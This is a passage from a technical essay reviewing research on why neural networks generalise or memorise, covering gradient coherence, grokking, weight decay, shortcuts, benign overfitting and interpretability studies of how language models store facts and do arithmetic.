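where $s$ is the same for all examples and $e_i$ belongs to example $i$ alone. The private parts are at right angles to one another and to $s$. Averaging over $n$ examples gives

$$\bar g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i=s+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

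The shared part keeps its full length, while each private part shrinks to $1/n$ of its length. If every part has length 1 and there are 100 examples, a gradient step moves the weights 100 times as far along $s$ as along any one $e_i$.

To first order, the step reduces the loss on an example by the learning rate times the dot product of $\bar g$ with that example's gradient. For a training example, the dot product is

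$$g_i\cdot\bar g=\lVert s\rVert^2+\frac{\lVert e_i\rVert^2}{n}=1.01$$

A new example with gradient $s+e_{\text{new}}$ improves by 1.00, almost as much as the training examples do. If the labels are random and the gradients have no shared part, a training example improves by only 0.01, so learning is about a hundred times slower, and a new example doesn't improve at all.

The shared part doesn't have to be large. With a hundred examples, a shared part only a tenth as long as each private part contributes 0.01 to the reduction, the same as the private part, so half of the progress on each training example carries over to new ones. With a million examples, a shared part a thousandth as long has the same effect. More data can therefore make it possible to learn a pattern that is barely detectable in any single example.

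As an explanation of generalisation, the argument has five steps:

1. Examples that follow the same pattern have gradients with a common part.
2. Training averages the gradients of many examples, so common parts add up and private parts do not.
3. The weights move in proportion to the average, so the largest changes are those that help many examples.
4. As these changes fit the examples, the errors shrink, and little remains to drive the private changes.
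5. A new example that follows the same pattern has the same common part, so its output improves too.

The second and third steps are simple algebra for plain gradient descent. The fourth holds only if the shared pattern is enough to give the right answers. The first and last are claims about how the network responds to the data, and they need evidence.

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposed this as the reason networks generalise. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates it with a linear model that has six weights. After a change of signs, every target is 1. Each of the four training examples has one feature of its own and one that all four share. Starting from zero, the weight on the shared feature grows four times as fast as the weight on each private feature. Training ends when the shared weight is 0.8 and each private weight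 is 0.2, because they then add up to the target of 1.

For a fifth example, not used in training, the common weight alone gives an output of 0.8. Without the common feature, each private weight has to grow to 1, and the output for the fifth example stays at 0. With 100 training examples, the common weight would end at 100/101, or about 0.99.

### Suppressing what only a few examples support

If private directions cause memorisation, removing them should prevent it. Chatterjee tested this on handwritten digits with random labels mixed in. Each training step used 100 images, and for each weight he clipped the most extreme of the 100 gradients before averaging them. When he clipped two or more at each end, the network's training accuracy never exceeded the share of labels that were still correct. With ordinary averaging, the same network could also learn the random labels.

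Clipping required too much computation for ImageNet, so Chatterjee and Zielinski computed the average gradient for each of three groups of 256 images and used the median of the three averages for each weight. An example whose gradient affects only one group then has little influence. They compared this method with ordinary averaging in a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and replaced none, half or all of the images with noise.

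With half of the images replaced, a network trained the ordinary way learned both the photographs and the noise, and its accuracy was 77 points higher on the training set than on test images. A network trained with medians learned the photographs but not the noise, which reduced this gap to 26 points. When all the images were noise, the network trained with medians learned nothing. This is stronger evidence than the order of learning provides, because the experiment changed only the supposed cause and kept the rest of the training the same.

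On the unaltered photographs, however, using medians reduced the gap only from 47 to 43 points. Either most of that gap has another cause, or the median of three large groups still lets through a lot that is specific to a few images.

Chatterjee and Zielinski also measured how much the gradients agree. With $m$ examples, their measure is

$$m\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

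The m-coherence of a sample of $m$ examples estimates how many of them, including itself, one example helps at a given training step. The value is 1 if all the gradients are at right angles and $m$ if they are identical. In a sample of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, it stayed around 20 while the ResNet-50 was learning and peaked at about 40. With noise instead of photographs, it usually stayed below 5. A value of 20 is substantial compared with the roughly 50 images the sample has of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

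AlexNet was an exception because the measure also reached 40 on noise. The gradients in its first layer were still almost at right angles, while those in the last layers agreed. Chatterjee and Zielinski conclude that an average over the whole network is a crude measure. They also proved a bound on the gap between training and test loss that tightens as the gradients agree more, but they call it extremely loose. In earlier work quoted in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), they described the connection between agreement and generalisation as "complicated".

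A harder problem is that the network determines which examples have similar gradients. Chatterjee and Zielinski discuss other researchers' work in which specially chosen starting weights made a network generalise much worse from the same data. That network responded differently to similar images from the start, so it fitted them separately. The argument about averages explains how training amplifies the similarities a network responds to, but not why networks with ordinary random starting weights so often respond to the similarities that matter for the task.

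### A race between pathways

In the linear model, the common weight grows faster by a constant factor. In a network with several layers, a lead can also compound, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the weights before and after it. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) worked out the consequences for networks in which different inputs can take different pathways.

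Imagine a network that receives messages in any of ten formats and has to convert them to any of ten others. It could use a separate pathway for each of the 100 routes, or one hidden layer for all of them. Let $M$ be the number of formats on each side and $P$ the number of routes that use a given pathway. If $B_1$ is the strength of the pathway's input and output weights, $B_2$ the strength of its hidden weights, and $E$ the remaining error, then

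$$\frac{dB_1}{dt}\propto\frac{\sqrt P}{M^2}\,B_1B_2E,\qquad\frac{dB_2}{dt}\propto\frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2E$$

When the pathways are equally strong, the hidden weights of a pathway that serves all 100 routes grow 100 times as fast as those of a pathway that serves one route, and its input and output weights grow ten times as fast. Once the shared pathway has learned the task, the error is zero, so the other pathways stop growing. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a race that the pathway with the most sharing wins.

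The smaller the starting weights, the more the shared pathway dominates. Suppose a shared and a private pathway each consist of two equal weights and contribute the product of those weights to the output. The weights grow in proportion to their size, and the growth rate is twice as high in the shared pathway. If all the weights start at 0.01, the private pathway's weights have only reached 0.1 when the shared pathway's reach 1, so the private pathway contributes 0.01 and the shared pathway contributes 1. If they all start at 0.5, the private pathway contributes 0.5 by the time the shared pathway contributes 1, so the solution is partly private.

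Saxe and colleagues found the same dependence in their networks. All the networks fitted the trained routes, but only those with small starting weights could handle routes they had not trained on. With large starting weights, the tangent kernel hardly changes during training, and the network uses its initial random features instead of forming a shared representation.

Whether the networks found the shared solution also depended on the number of trained routes. In simulations with ten input and ten output domains, they found it reliably once each input had trained with about four of the ten outputs. Saxe and colleagues then built larger tests from image collections by rotating the inputs and rearranging the labels, which gave 10,000 combinations for handwritten digits and 1,600 for CIFAR10. After training on about 40 percent of the combinations, the networks were nearly perfect on the rest.

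The main limitation is that the researchers set the switches that open and close the pathways, while a language model also has to learn which input and output are in use. The theory also assumes that everything except the switches is linear. Still, simpler linear networks without switches behave in a related way. According to *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021), they learn the strongest correlations in the data first and memorise noise late in training.

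### Most random weights compute something simple

Another explanation does not depend on gradients. Perhaps most weight settings that fit the training data compute simple functions, so almost any method of finding such a setting would lead to a rule. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using a network small enough that they could catalogue its behaviour. It has seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output.

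Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, ways to assign one of two answers to each combination. If random weights produced all of these functions equally often, even ten billion samples would almost certainly all be different. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew that many samples and found some functions again and again. The frequencies closely followed a curve that gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89.

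The common functions were all simple. This agrees with a bound from information theory,

$$P(f)\le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is roughly the length of the shortest description of the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. A rule such as "answer yes if the first input is yes" has a short description. A table of 128 unrelated answers needs all 128 bits, so random weights hardly ever produce it.

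Valle Pérez and colleagues extend their argument from random weights to trained ones by assuming that training picks nearly at random among the weight settings that fit the training data. If a rule and a table both fit, and random weights produce the rule a billion times as often, then training would also find the rule a billion times as often. As evidence, they point out that networks also generalise when trained without gradients, which Chatterjee's argument can't explain because it relies on averaging gradients.

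The experiment with medians, however, is hard to explain by counting weight settings, because it changed what the network memorised by changing only the steps. Chatterjee and Zielinski report another result against the idea that training simply tries out functions in order of complexity. A ResNet-50 trained on hard ImageNet photographs classified only 17 percent of easy ones correctly, compared with 71 percent for one trained on other easy photographs. If the idea were right, the hard images, which a network learns late, would need more complex functions, and a network that had learned them should also handle the easy ones.

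Both explanations could be partly right. Random weights could favour simple functions from the start, while gradient steps amplify whatever the examples have in common. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) argue that good generalisation requires structured data as well as a bias towards simplicity. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, and they found that the bias exactly counteracts the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

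How simple a function is also depends on the language used to describe it, since the same function can have a shorter description in one language than in another. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) notes that one could choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity on finite data. A bias towards simple functions helps only if the functions that are simple for a network resemble the ones that occur in the world.

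### Weight decay and the cost of a table

Weight decay also favours shared solutions, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the linear model with 100 training examples, the private weights alone can fit every example if each weight is 1, which gives a sum of 100. The common weight alone can fit them all with a value of 1, which gives a sum of 1. Each new example adds 1 to the sum for the private solution and nothing to the sum for the shared one.

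*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* claims more generally that minimising the size of the weights strongly favours algorithmically simple solutions. Chatterjee and Zielinski describe weight decay as a background force that only directions supported by many examples can overcome. Networks can generalise without weight decay, as Zhang and colleagues showed, but in some tasks it determines whether they learn a rule or memorise a lookup table.

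### Grokking

Grokking is generalisation that appears long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers first noticed it in 2021 in very small networks. It makes a good test case because the same network first memorises and then generalises, and the tasks are simple enough that researchers can work out what the network has learned.

Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained a network on 1,200 sequences of thirty ones and zeros. The task was to predict whether the first three digits contain an odd number of ones, so the other 27 were irrelevant. The network first memorised the answers using all thirty digits, and its accuracy on new sequences was no better than chance. Much later in training, that accuracy suddenly rose to 100 percent.

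The weights changed far less suddenly than accuracy did. Most of them moved smoothly from one solution to the other as weight decay shrank the connections to the distracting digits, and accuracy jumped when the last of these connections disappeared. The training loss rose slightly before the jump, because shrinking the weights made the network somewhat less confident in its answers.

The best-known task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Pearce and colleagues used a clock with 67 hours, so 66 + 2 gives 1. They kept some of the 4,489 possible pairs of numbers for testing. The network has 3,216 weights. It receives each number as a one-hot input, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 lies between 4 and 6.

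The general solution turned out to use trigonometry. The network places each number $a$ on a circle, at an angle of $2\pi ka/67$ for some whole number $k$, and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. Products of these numbers give the cosine and sine of the sum, for example

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

The hidden units supply the products approximately. Squaring $\cos x+\cos y$, for instance, produces the term $2\cos x\cos y$, and ReLU units come close enough to squaring. Each possible answer $c$ then receives a score proportional to

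$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{67}\right)$$

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. Sums above 67 need no special treatment, because they wrap around the circle.

With $k=1$, an answer that is off by one scores 0.996, which is hard to distinguish from 1. The network therefore used four circles, with $k$ equal to 4, 5, 7 and 26. If the four count equally, an answer that is off by one scores only 0.46 on average.

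A table needs a separate entry for every pair of numbers, while the circles use the same few weights for all pairs. Each training pair that contains 5 therefore helps place 5 correctly for the other pairs that contain it. Pearce and colleagues also built a version by placing the numbers on a circle by hand and training the rest. It solved the whole task with five hidden units and 20 weights.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues had recovered the same kind of algorithm from a one-layer transformer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They divided training into three phases: memorisation, gradual formation of the trigonometric circuit, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorised answers. The circuit formed well before test accuracy jumped. The sudden jump came mostly from removing the memorised answers, which had been masking the circuit's output.

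### Why the table came first

Grokking seems to contradict the claim that training learns shared patterns before private ones, but I think the inputs explain most of this. Different one-hot numbers share no input weights, and the hidden features are random at the start, so a correction for 5 + 9 has no useful direction in common with one for 6 + 8. The common part of their gradients appears only after the network begins to arrange the numbers on circles. Photographs of frogs, by contrast, resemble one another from the beginning. Pearce and colleagues mention another possible reason, that there may be many more ways to memorise a training set than to generalise from it.

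In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues explained the later switch from memorising to generalising in terms of circuit efficiency. They call a circuit efficient if it gives the right answers high scores with small weights. The memorising circuit is quick to learn but becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while the general circuit is slow to learn but its efficiency stays the same. Weight decay therefore favours the general circuit once the training set exceeds a critical size.

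Suppose each memorised pair adds 1 to the weight penalty and the general circuit adds 300. The general circuit then has the lower penalty with 1,000 training pairs, but the table does with 200. The theory therefore predicts that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if its training continues on a small enough part of the data. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. Near the critical size they also found networks that switched only partly, also as predicted. These are good tests of the theory because nobody had looked for either effect before.

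The account depends on details of the network. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the thirty-digit task with different settings. With too little weight decay, the networks memorised the examples without generalising. With more, they memorised first and generalised later, and with still more they generalised straight away. Too much weight decay stopped them from learning anything.

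For modular addition, weight decay didn't help unless the researchers split at least one of the two weight matrices into a product of two matrices. When neither matrix is split, the general solution has large weights, so weight decay penalises it. Which solution weight decay penalises least therefore depends on how the designer arranges the weights. One small network without weight decay began to generalise and then switched to memorising, although its embeddings kept their regular waves.

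More recently, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues have questioned whether weight decay is essential. They argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) that networks without it often stop learning too early because of rounding errors. After such a network has fitted its training data, it keeps scaling up its scores until the computer can no longer represent the remaining errors, and learning stalls. When the researchers prevented this, networks grokked without weight decay. Efficiency may therefore explain which solution weight decay favours, but it may not be the only route to a general one.

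It is less clear how much of this applies to large language models. Pearce and colleagues suggest that such models may be grokking many things at different speeds, which would be hard to see in a single loss curve. Language models also train on most of their text only once or a few times, whereas the small networks train on the same examples thousands of times.

### From stored examples to stored features

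The size of the training set can also change what a network stores. Henighan, Carter and colleagues studied this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), using the toy model of superposition with two hidden units. Earlier experiments had trained that model on an endless supply of fresh examples, but they trained it repeatedly on a fixed set and varied the set's size.

With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction. The directions for five examples could form a regular pentagon, while those for the underlying features had no obvious order. With very many examples, the feature directions formed the polygon instead. With intermediate amounts of data, neither arrangement was clean, and the loss on new examples was higher than with less data.

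The same weights and geometry can therefore hold either a table of examples or a set of reusable features. A network that gives each example its own direction soon runs out of capacity as examples are added, whereas a direction for a feature serves every example that contains it. Pressures like this can't explain every regular arrangement, because networks sometimes store even memorised facts geometrically when a plain table would seem to be enough.

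### Shared but wrong

A pattern shared by many training examples may not be the one the designer intended. Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels, and almost all the cows stand on grass and almost all the camels on sand. The background is then a shared feature too, and the argument about averages gives no reason to expect the network to learn the animal rather than the background.

The network may even rely more on the background than on the animal's shape if the background stands out more. For example, a linear model might start with its weights at zero and be trained to output 1 for cows and −1 for camels. In the training images, the background has a value of 3 for cows and −3 for camels, and the shape has a value of 1 for cows and −1 for camels. The background's weight grows three times as fast as the shape's, and its value is also three times as large, so the background supplies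 0.9 of the output and the shape only 0.1. A cow on sand then gets −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so the model classifies it as a camel.

Researchers call such features shortcuts. A test set from the same source doesn't reveal them, because the cows in it also stand on grass. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues for distrusting simple solutions to hard problems, since they are likely to rely on superficial features that happen to work in the training context. Its remedy starts with a network too small to solve the real problem. If this network still does well on a dataset, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

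This objection limits all of these explanations. Agreement between gradients, a bias towards simple functions and weight decay all favour solutions that many examples support or that are simple to represent. None of them distinguishes a cause from a coincidence that holds throughout the training data.

### Exceptions worth memorising

The linear model shows how a network can memorise an exception with little effect on what it has learned about other cases. Memorisation is therefore not always a failure that a better training method would prevent, though the explanations seem to imply that it is. In an example with 100 birds, each bird has one private feature and one feature common to all of them. The target is 1 for the 99 birds that can fly and −1 for the other, a penguin.

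Training from zero ends with a common weight of 98/101, or 0.97, and a private weight of −1.97 for the penguin. These add up to −1, so the network fits the exception exactly. Its other predictions hardly change. A new bird with no private feature gets 0.97, compared with 0.99 if all 100 birds could fly. Fitting the penguin would do just as little harm if it were really a sparrow with the wrong label.

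This is a simple case of benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the errors in its training data and still predicts well. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2020) gives the conditions for linear models. The data must have many more directions that hardly matter for prediction than there are training examples, so that the errors can spread over them. Without these extra directions, fitting an exception also changes the predictions for other examples. For instance, if the penguin's private feature were black-and-white plumage, which magpies share, the network would wrongly predict that magpies can't fly.

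Memorising the penguin can also help. The network will then give the right answer, −1, for a second penguin with the same feature, whereas a network that had ignored the first would predict that it flies. Vitaly Feldman makes the general argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). Many kinds of data have a long tail of rare types, which may each occur only once in the training set. A learner can't tell a rare type from a mistake when it has seen only one example. If it ignores all such examples, it will fail on every rare type in the test data, and there can be many of these in total. To get close to the best possible accuracy, it has to fit these single examples, including the mistakes.

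By this argument, methods that suppress private directions also suppress rare facts. A median over a group of examples, for instance, would remove the penguin's weight along with the wrong labels. Such methods could help when the data contain many errors but hurt when they contain many rare facts.

*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay reviewing this research, adds that memorisation early in training may even help a network find general solutions. In several experiments it mentions, repeating some examples frequently sped up the learning of mechanisms that also worked for other inputs.

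The essay also gives a case in which memorisation clearly hurts. When researchers change a well-known brainteaser so that its solution becomes trivial, language models often still follow the pattern of the original answer. The essay suggests that this overfitting might still be benign in the technical sense, if it harms performance only on similar-sounding problems.

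## Lookup-like mechanisms inside trained networks

A table can describe any network, or any single neuron, by listing the output for each of a finite set of inputs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example of an imaginary neuron that outputs 3 for the basketball player LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and so on through a list of athletes. Such a description is exact, but it exists even for networks that have learned a general rule, so it can't show whether a network works like a table.

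The three properties of a lookup table (independent entries, local writes and no entry for unseen inputs) are a stricter test. Inputs can share every weight and still have independent entries, as the rotated keys for France and Germany did. The test concerns how the outputs for different inputs depend on one another, which can vary with what one counts as an input.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

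Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each of these layers works as a collection of memory cells. The layer has two matrices, $K$ and $V$, with a nonlinear function $f$ between them, and one can write its output as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=f(xK^\top)\,V=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

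Each hidden unit $i$ has a key $k_i$ (a row of $K$) and a value $v_i$ (a row of $V$). The dot product of the input with $k_i$ determines the coefficient $m_i$, and the layer outputs the sum of the values weighted by their coefficients. The layer is therefore an associative memory with a nonlinear function between the keys and the values.

The nonlinear function can remove crosstalk. The keys for France, (1, 0), and Germany, (0.6, 0.8), have a dot product of 0.6. Suppose each cell subtracts 0.6 from its dot product before the ReLU. (Feed-forward layers usually include such constants, though the formula above omits them.) France and Germany then each activate their own cell with a strength of 0.4 and don't activate the other's. Austria's key, (0.8, 0.6), still activates both cells, Germany's more strongly. If each cell subtracts 0.97 instead, France and Germany still activate their own cells,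 though weakly, and Austria activates neither, so the layer has all three properties of a lookup table.

A feed-forward layer can therefore be a table if its keys are selective enough. To find out what trained keys respond to, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer language model with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and searched the training text for the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these examples and found at least one for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the examples often had the same last word. For example, one key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, the examples more often shared a subject, such as television shows.

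The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output table to find its top-scoring next token. In the lower ten layers, this token almost never matched the one that followed the key's strongest example. In the upper layers, the two matched for up to 3.5 percent of cells. A token picked at random from the vocabulary would match in only 0.0004 percent of cases, but this is a weak comparison because a few common words make up much of any text. A few cells worked much like entries for phrases. The top-scoring token for one cell in layer 15 was "part", which was the next word in 92 percent of the cell's 50 strongest examples, including one with the phrase "in large part".

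A typical input activated 10 to 50 percent of the cells in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000 cells. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's output favoured a token that no single cell favoured, which could not happen if the layer simply retrieved one entry. The annotations covered only the examples that activated each key most strongly, so they don't describe what a cell contributes when it is one of hundreds that are weakly active.

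The algebra also shows how far a write to this memory spreads. The gradient for a value is its coefficient times the error signal at the layer's output:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}=m_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\mathrm{FF}(x)}$$

With ReLU, a training step on one context leaves the values of inactive cells unchanged, as in a table. The step affects another context to the extent that both activate the same cells. Two contexts that each activate a random tenth of the 4,096 cells share about 41 of them, and two that each activate a random half share about 1,024. Similar contexts share more, because the keys respond to patterns they have in common. Updates are therefore partly local, and an unseen context still gets an output from whichever cells it activates.

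Later work has kept the algebra but made the picture of separate entries less plausible. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper, calls retrieval one interpretation of these layers. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the correct answer. A fact can therefore have several partial records instead of a single entry.

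Attempts to edit facts also suggest that a fact is not stored in a single entry. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a page of course notes, describes a critique of ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding one outer product to a feed-forward matrix. The critics found that they could also change a fact by editing weights outside the location that tracing methods had identified. If the fact had only one entry, an edit elsewhere should have failed, unless it added a new record that outweighed the old one.

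Engineers can also construct feed-forward layers that store a chosen set of facts, without training the layers. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) describe a method in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, but say it is still unclear how ordinary trained models store facts.

### Athletes and their sports

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They gave it prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

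They found that the model recalls the sport in three stages. In layers 0 and 1, attention gathers the parts of the name at its last token. The feed-forward blocks in layers 2 to 6 turn this combined name into a list of numbers from which a linear classifier can read the sport. Later attention heads then carry the sport to the end of the prompt. After the researchers removed most of the other parts, the reduced network, with about 50,000 neurons in its five feed-forward blocks, still identified 86 percent of the sports.

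The middle stage depends only on the name, so its task is to look up a name and return a sport. It can't do this by adding separate scores for the first name and surname. Suppose a total of 1 or more meant basketball. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, so the scores for their four names must add up to at least 2. The same four names make up Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so at least one of these would also reach 1 and be labelled basketball. Some neurons therefore have to respond to the combination of first name and surname.

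Nanda and colleagues found evidence against the simplest explanation of how the model recalls facts about Michael Jordan, in which certain neurons recognise "Michael" followed by "Jordan" and directly output everything the model knows about him. If this were right, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Jordan. The researchers replaced the activity of one neuron at a time with its activity for another input, and measured the effect on the model's recall of several facts about him. How much a neuron mattered for one fact correlated little with how much it mattered for another. The later blocks also depended on results from the earlier ones, contrary to this explanation.

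Another possibility was that the early blocks scramble each name into a code unrelated to the codes for similar names, and the later blocks look up the code. Engram's hash functions do something like this by design. A scrambled code should contain no information about the sport, but classifiers could read the sport more and more accurately throughout the early blocks. Known names also produced larger outputs than unknown ones from layer 1 onwards. In favour of the hypothesis, the representations of names such as Michael Smith and John Jordan couldn't account for a large part of the model's representation of Michael Jordan. Nanda and colleagues concluded that there was some truth in the hypothesis but couldn't establish how much.

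They also found a neuron in layer 5 that was more active for baseball players than for other athletes. This remained true when they used only the part of each athlete's representation that the other athletes did not share, so the neuron seemed to respond partly to individuals. It was also active in other text about sport, so it may take part both in recalling particular players and in something more general.

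These experiments don't show whether each athlete has an independent entry, because nobody changed one athlete's sport and checked the rest. A commenter under the post suggested training the model on one changed sport to see which weights move. Nanda replied that this can't distinguish editing the old fact from adding a new one that cancels it, and that ROME inserts "louder facts that drown out the old ones". Checking the answers for the other 1,499 athletes would still show whether the change affected only that athlete, though not where the fact is stored.

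In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative". The team advised treating the early layers as a black box that turns names into useful representations, and studying how later layers use those representations.

### Why memorisation may have no steps to explain

The team also asked whether a better method could have succeeded. In a companion post, Google DeepMind argues that nobody should expect a detailed explanation of pure memorisation, by which it means a task where other examples are no help with a new one beyond showing which answers are common. The argument has four steps:

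1. A useful feature shared by many inputs, such as an edge in a photograph, would let a network generalise to new inputs.
2. In pure memorisation, generalisation is impossible, so no such feature is available. Many athletes are called George, but this doesn't determine their sport.
3. The network's intermediate results must therefore either describe something irrelevant or combine individual examples in a way that has no shorter description than a list.
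4. An explanation made up of meaningful intermediate steps is then impossible, and all that remains is to write out the table.

The team trained small networks to give random labels to pairs of whole numbers, and these networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia. By this argument, the athlete task itself, as well as the tools, made Pythia hard to interpret.

Few real tasks are pure memorisation, however. Most English plurals follow a rule, but a learner has to memorise "children". Knowing one fact can also help predict another, even when neither follows from a general rule. Matching athletes to their sports was close to pure memorisation, but a classifier given only the last part of an athlete's name did better than one with no information, perhaps because names and sports both vary between cultures. To the extent that such rules of thumb help, a network could represent them in a recognisable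 way.

The third step also assumes that training won't produce useful shared features when the task gives no reason for them to form, but they might form anyway.

### A small table for adding numbers

Researchers at Anthropic found features that resemble table entries in addition, a task that does have a rule. In a 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, they traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their method replaces the model's feed-forward layers with an imitation built from features that are easier to describe than neurons, then traces how these features affect one another and the output.

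The model used two pathways in parallel to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the sum. In this pathway, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated another for a sum near 92. The other pathway calculated the exact final digit. There, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the pathways determined the answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. This method gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

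When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The traced features did not work this way. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from the explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

The feature for 6 and 9 works much like an entry in an addition table. If order doesn't matter, a table of final digits needs 55 entries, whereas a table of all sums of two two-digit numbers needs 4,095. The smaller table also works for longer numbers, because the final digit of a sum depends only on the final digits of the numbers added.

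The same feature was active in text that contained no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted an end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. Only the final digit changed, as it would if the model had used the wrong entry in a table of final digits.

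A model can use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 made the model more likely to output "9", but they also passed 9 on to the features for multiplication. Other features, which detected that the calculation had another step, helped the model arrive at 27.

Whether this mechanism counts as a lookup table depends on what is treated as the input, as it did for the embedding table. If the input is a pair of final digits, each pair seems to have its own entry, and the journal experiment suggests that the model can use one entry in place of another. Nobody has shown that training can change one entry without affecting the rest, and behaviour on an unseen pair can't be tested because all 55 pairs appear many times in the training data of a model like this. If the input is the whole context, none of the three properties holds. Sums, citations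 and astronomical tables all use the entry for 6 and 9, so changing it would affect all of them, and the model can also use it for a citation it has never seen.

The shared weights before the small table do most of the generalising. They must detect that a citation calls for addition and find the two numbers, even though one of them, 1959, isn't in the text. The researchers do not establish how the model does this. The table needs only 55 entries because the model has already reduced the context to two final digits.

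The entries might also be partly a product of the method. Researchers usually train such replacements to use few features at a time, which could split a smoother code into separate pieces. One could describe the behaviour of the small network that learned clock arithmetic with a feature for every pair of numbers, even though it added numbers by placing them on circles. The experiment with the journal shows that the feature matters to the model, but not that the weights store each pair separately.

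### Facts stored as a map

The path-finding experiments in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) are a better test of whether neural networks store arbitrary facts as tables. Each fact is an edge, a connection between two points (nodes) in an artificial graph. Each node has its own token. No rule determines which nodes are connected, so a model has to memorise every edge.

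They compare two ways of storing the edges. Let $f(u)[v]$ be the score that the model gives node $v$ as the next token after node $u$, and let $\Phi(u)$ be the embedding of $u$. In associative storage,

$$f(u)[v]=\Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v),\qquad W\approx\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\Phi(u)\,\Phi(v)^\top$$

where $E$ is the set of edges. The embeddings are random or at right angles, and only the matrix $W$ contains information about which nodes are connected. The score is high for pairs that appeared together in training and close to zero for all others. In geometric storage, the matrix disappears:

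$$f(u)[v]=\Phi_{\text{geom}}(u)\cdot\Phi_{\text{geom}}(v)$$

The embeddings themselves now contain the information. They work like a map on which connected nodes are close together, though nodes without an edge between them can also be close.

Two short paths, A–B–C and D–E–F, illustrate the difference. Suppose A and C have the embedding (0.59, 0), B has (0.84, 0), D and F have (0, 0.59), and E has (0, 0.84).

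| Pair | Edge in the training data | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | 1 | 0.50 |
| A and C | no | 0 | 0.35 |
| A and D | no | 0 | 0 |

The geometric scores show that A and C belong to the same path, although no training example contained both. The associative scores don't distinguish C from D as partners for A. To connect A with C, the model would have to look up B from A and then C from B.

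Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested their models on path-star graphs, in which many paths of equal length lead out from a central node, the root. Given the last node of a path, the model has to produce the whole path, starting from the root. The first node after the root is difficult to predict because each path offers a different candidate. After that, each node has only one possible successor. The easiest method is to follow the edges backwards from the last node, but the model must do this before it outputs anything.

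The models trained on every edge in both directions and on the complete paths for 75 percent of the end nodes. The remaining paths, used for testing, shared only the root with the training paths. The models had seen every edge of these test paths, but never the paths as a whole. On graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes and 10,000 paths, a transformer and Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, both predicted unseen paths with up to 100 percent accuracy. A random guess at the first node would be right once in 10,000 tries.

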